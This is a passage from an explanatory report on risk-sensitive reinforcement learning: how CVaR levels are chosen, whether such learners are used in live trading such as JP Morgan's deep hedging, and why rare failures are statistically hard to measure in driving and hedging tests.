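A higher average is welcome, but it is also a sign that the baseline was weak. No policy can have a higher expected return than the best risk-neutral policy, so unless the difference is due to chance, the risk-neutral learners had not found that policy. Caution may have helped the learning itself, for example by keeping it away from poor solutions. A doctor therefore cannot use the result to estimate how much average benefit a fully trained system would give up for better outcomes in the worst cases. This argument does not apply to Zeng and Dixit's robots, because their average improved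 in conditions for which neither policy had been trained.

In the same HIV study, a learner with a nested risk measure did worse. It learned from a fixed set of past treatments, using an algorithm that already avoids actions missing from the data. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of caution together kept it from reaching high-reward states, which lowered both its average and its worst-case performance.

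### Who decides how cautious to be

Chen and colleagues trained on the worst 5% of outcomes, the HIV researchers on the worst 10%, and Zeng and Dixit compared algorithms at 25%. These are conventional round numbers, and a different choice could change the results. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that navigation researchers typically train with a fixed or randomly chosen CVaR level, then adjust it in use by hand or from sensor readings. Their method trains on many weightings of the return's quantiles, then prepares the policy for the worst of them. This reduces the tuning but makes the policy more conservative.

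For exponential utility, Jonnalagadda and colleagues start from a normalized preference and check it against the cumulants of the observed returns. This check can detect a setting where the mean-variance approximation fails, but it cannot determine how much a collision matters.

Zeng and Dixit expect a cautious policy to be too slow on flat ground and a risk-neutral one to fail on rough ground, so they train several policies and use a bandit algorithm to choose one for the robot. The algorithm tries each policy and gradually uses those with the best results more often. In their tests, it settled on the best policy within two minutes. However, it selects for the highest average return in the new environment, so this selection is risk-neutral. It also has to try every policy at least once, including any that might make the robot fall.

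Trading has a more natural source for the level of risk aversion, because clients can specify it more precisely than patients or passengers usually do. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) explains that a broker's clients can state how much market risk they will accept while the broker carries out an order.

### Is any of it in routine use?

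No public source clearly confirms that any risk-sensitive learner is in routine operation. The tests on physical robots were experiments, and the driving, energy and medical studies were done in simulation or on paper.

JP Morgan comes closest to using risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in a live system. By 2018, Bacoyannis and colleagues at the bank were running the second generation of a reinforcement learning engine that places orders on exchanges. In the paper that reports this, they argue that finance needs learners that account for the tails of the outcome distribution, and they set out a Bellman equation based on certainty equivalents. But they present this equation as an extension of the standard method and do not state that the live engine uses it.

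The bank also has a "deep hedging" program, in which neural networks learn to hedge options. The bank first used machine learning for part of its portfolio of ordinary index options, according to *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* in the trade publication Risk.net. *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* reports that the bank began tests in October 2021 on cliquets, options whose terms reset on a schedule. *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets* later reported that the system for cliquets on the Euro Stoxx index was live.

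In the original deep hedging paper, published in 2018, Hans Buehler and colleagues train the network to minimize a convex risk measure. The live system therefore probably uses a risk-sensitive objective, but the bank may have changed it. Buehler told Risk.net that the benefits were faster hedging and larger trading volumes, neither of which is evidence that the bank has had fewer or smaller extreme losses.

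### Counting rare failures

The best driving method crashed on 2.8% of left turns, or 14 times in 500 episodes, in traffic that the researchers had made deliberately difficult. A test of this size can distinguish 2.8% from 17.6%, but it is too small to assess performance at the failure rates that a road would require. Even a method with no collisions in 500 episodes could plausibly have a true collision rate of 0.6%.

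Comparing two good policies takes far more data. Suppose a cautious policy halves a failure rate of 1%. A tester needs about 4,700 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the original rate is one in 10,000, the tester needs about 470,000 runs of each, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

Real data can also contain fewer independent failures than it seems. The hedging test covers 1,386 starting dates, but most of the 40-day episodes overlap. Only about 35 separate episodes fit into the period, so the worst 5% is fewer than two episodes. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated two intervals for the improvement in CVaR. Treating each starting date as a separate case gave 1.1 to 3.8 points, while resampling the history in blocks of 63 trading days gave −2.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. All five training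 runs beat delta hedging, but they used the same market history, so they aren't five independent tests.

More runs in a simulator solve this problem only if the simulator includes the failures that happen in reality. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters by training the same learner in different artificial markets and testing it on the same real data:

| Training market | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
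|---|---|
| Simulated prices, constant volatility | 1.0% larger |
| Simulated prices, changing volatility | 1.1% smaller |
| Real index prices, option values from a formula | 1.9% smaller |
| Real index prices and real option prices | 3.3% smaller |

(Each figure is an average over three training runs, so the last one differs slightly from the 3.1% for all five.) With constant volatility, the learner never encountered a crash in training. Deep hedging has had similar trouble. In a study described in *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough*, also from Risk.net, it did 30% worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations.

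Too little data can have the same effect as a poor simulator. In a small driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a car can take a long, safe road or a shortcut across three hazardous squares. The shortcut is better on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The learner plans only from a fixed set of past data. If the squares are equally dangerous, data with five crossings of each has about a 21% chance of containing no crash.

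A learner that minimized CVaR under its single best estimate of the probabilities took the shortcut when the data contained too few examples of the hazard. It chose the long road once it had enough data to estimate the crash rate accurately. A third approach, which planned for a set of models compatible with the data, never crashed, however little data it had.
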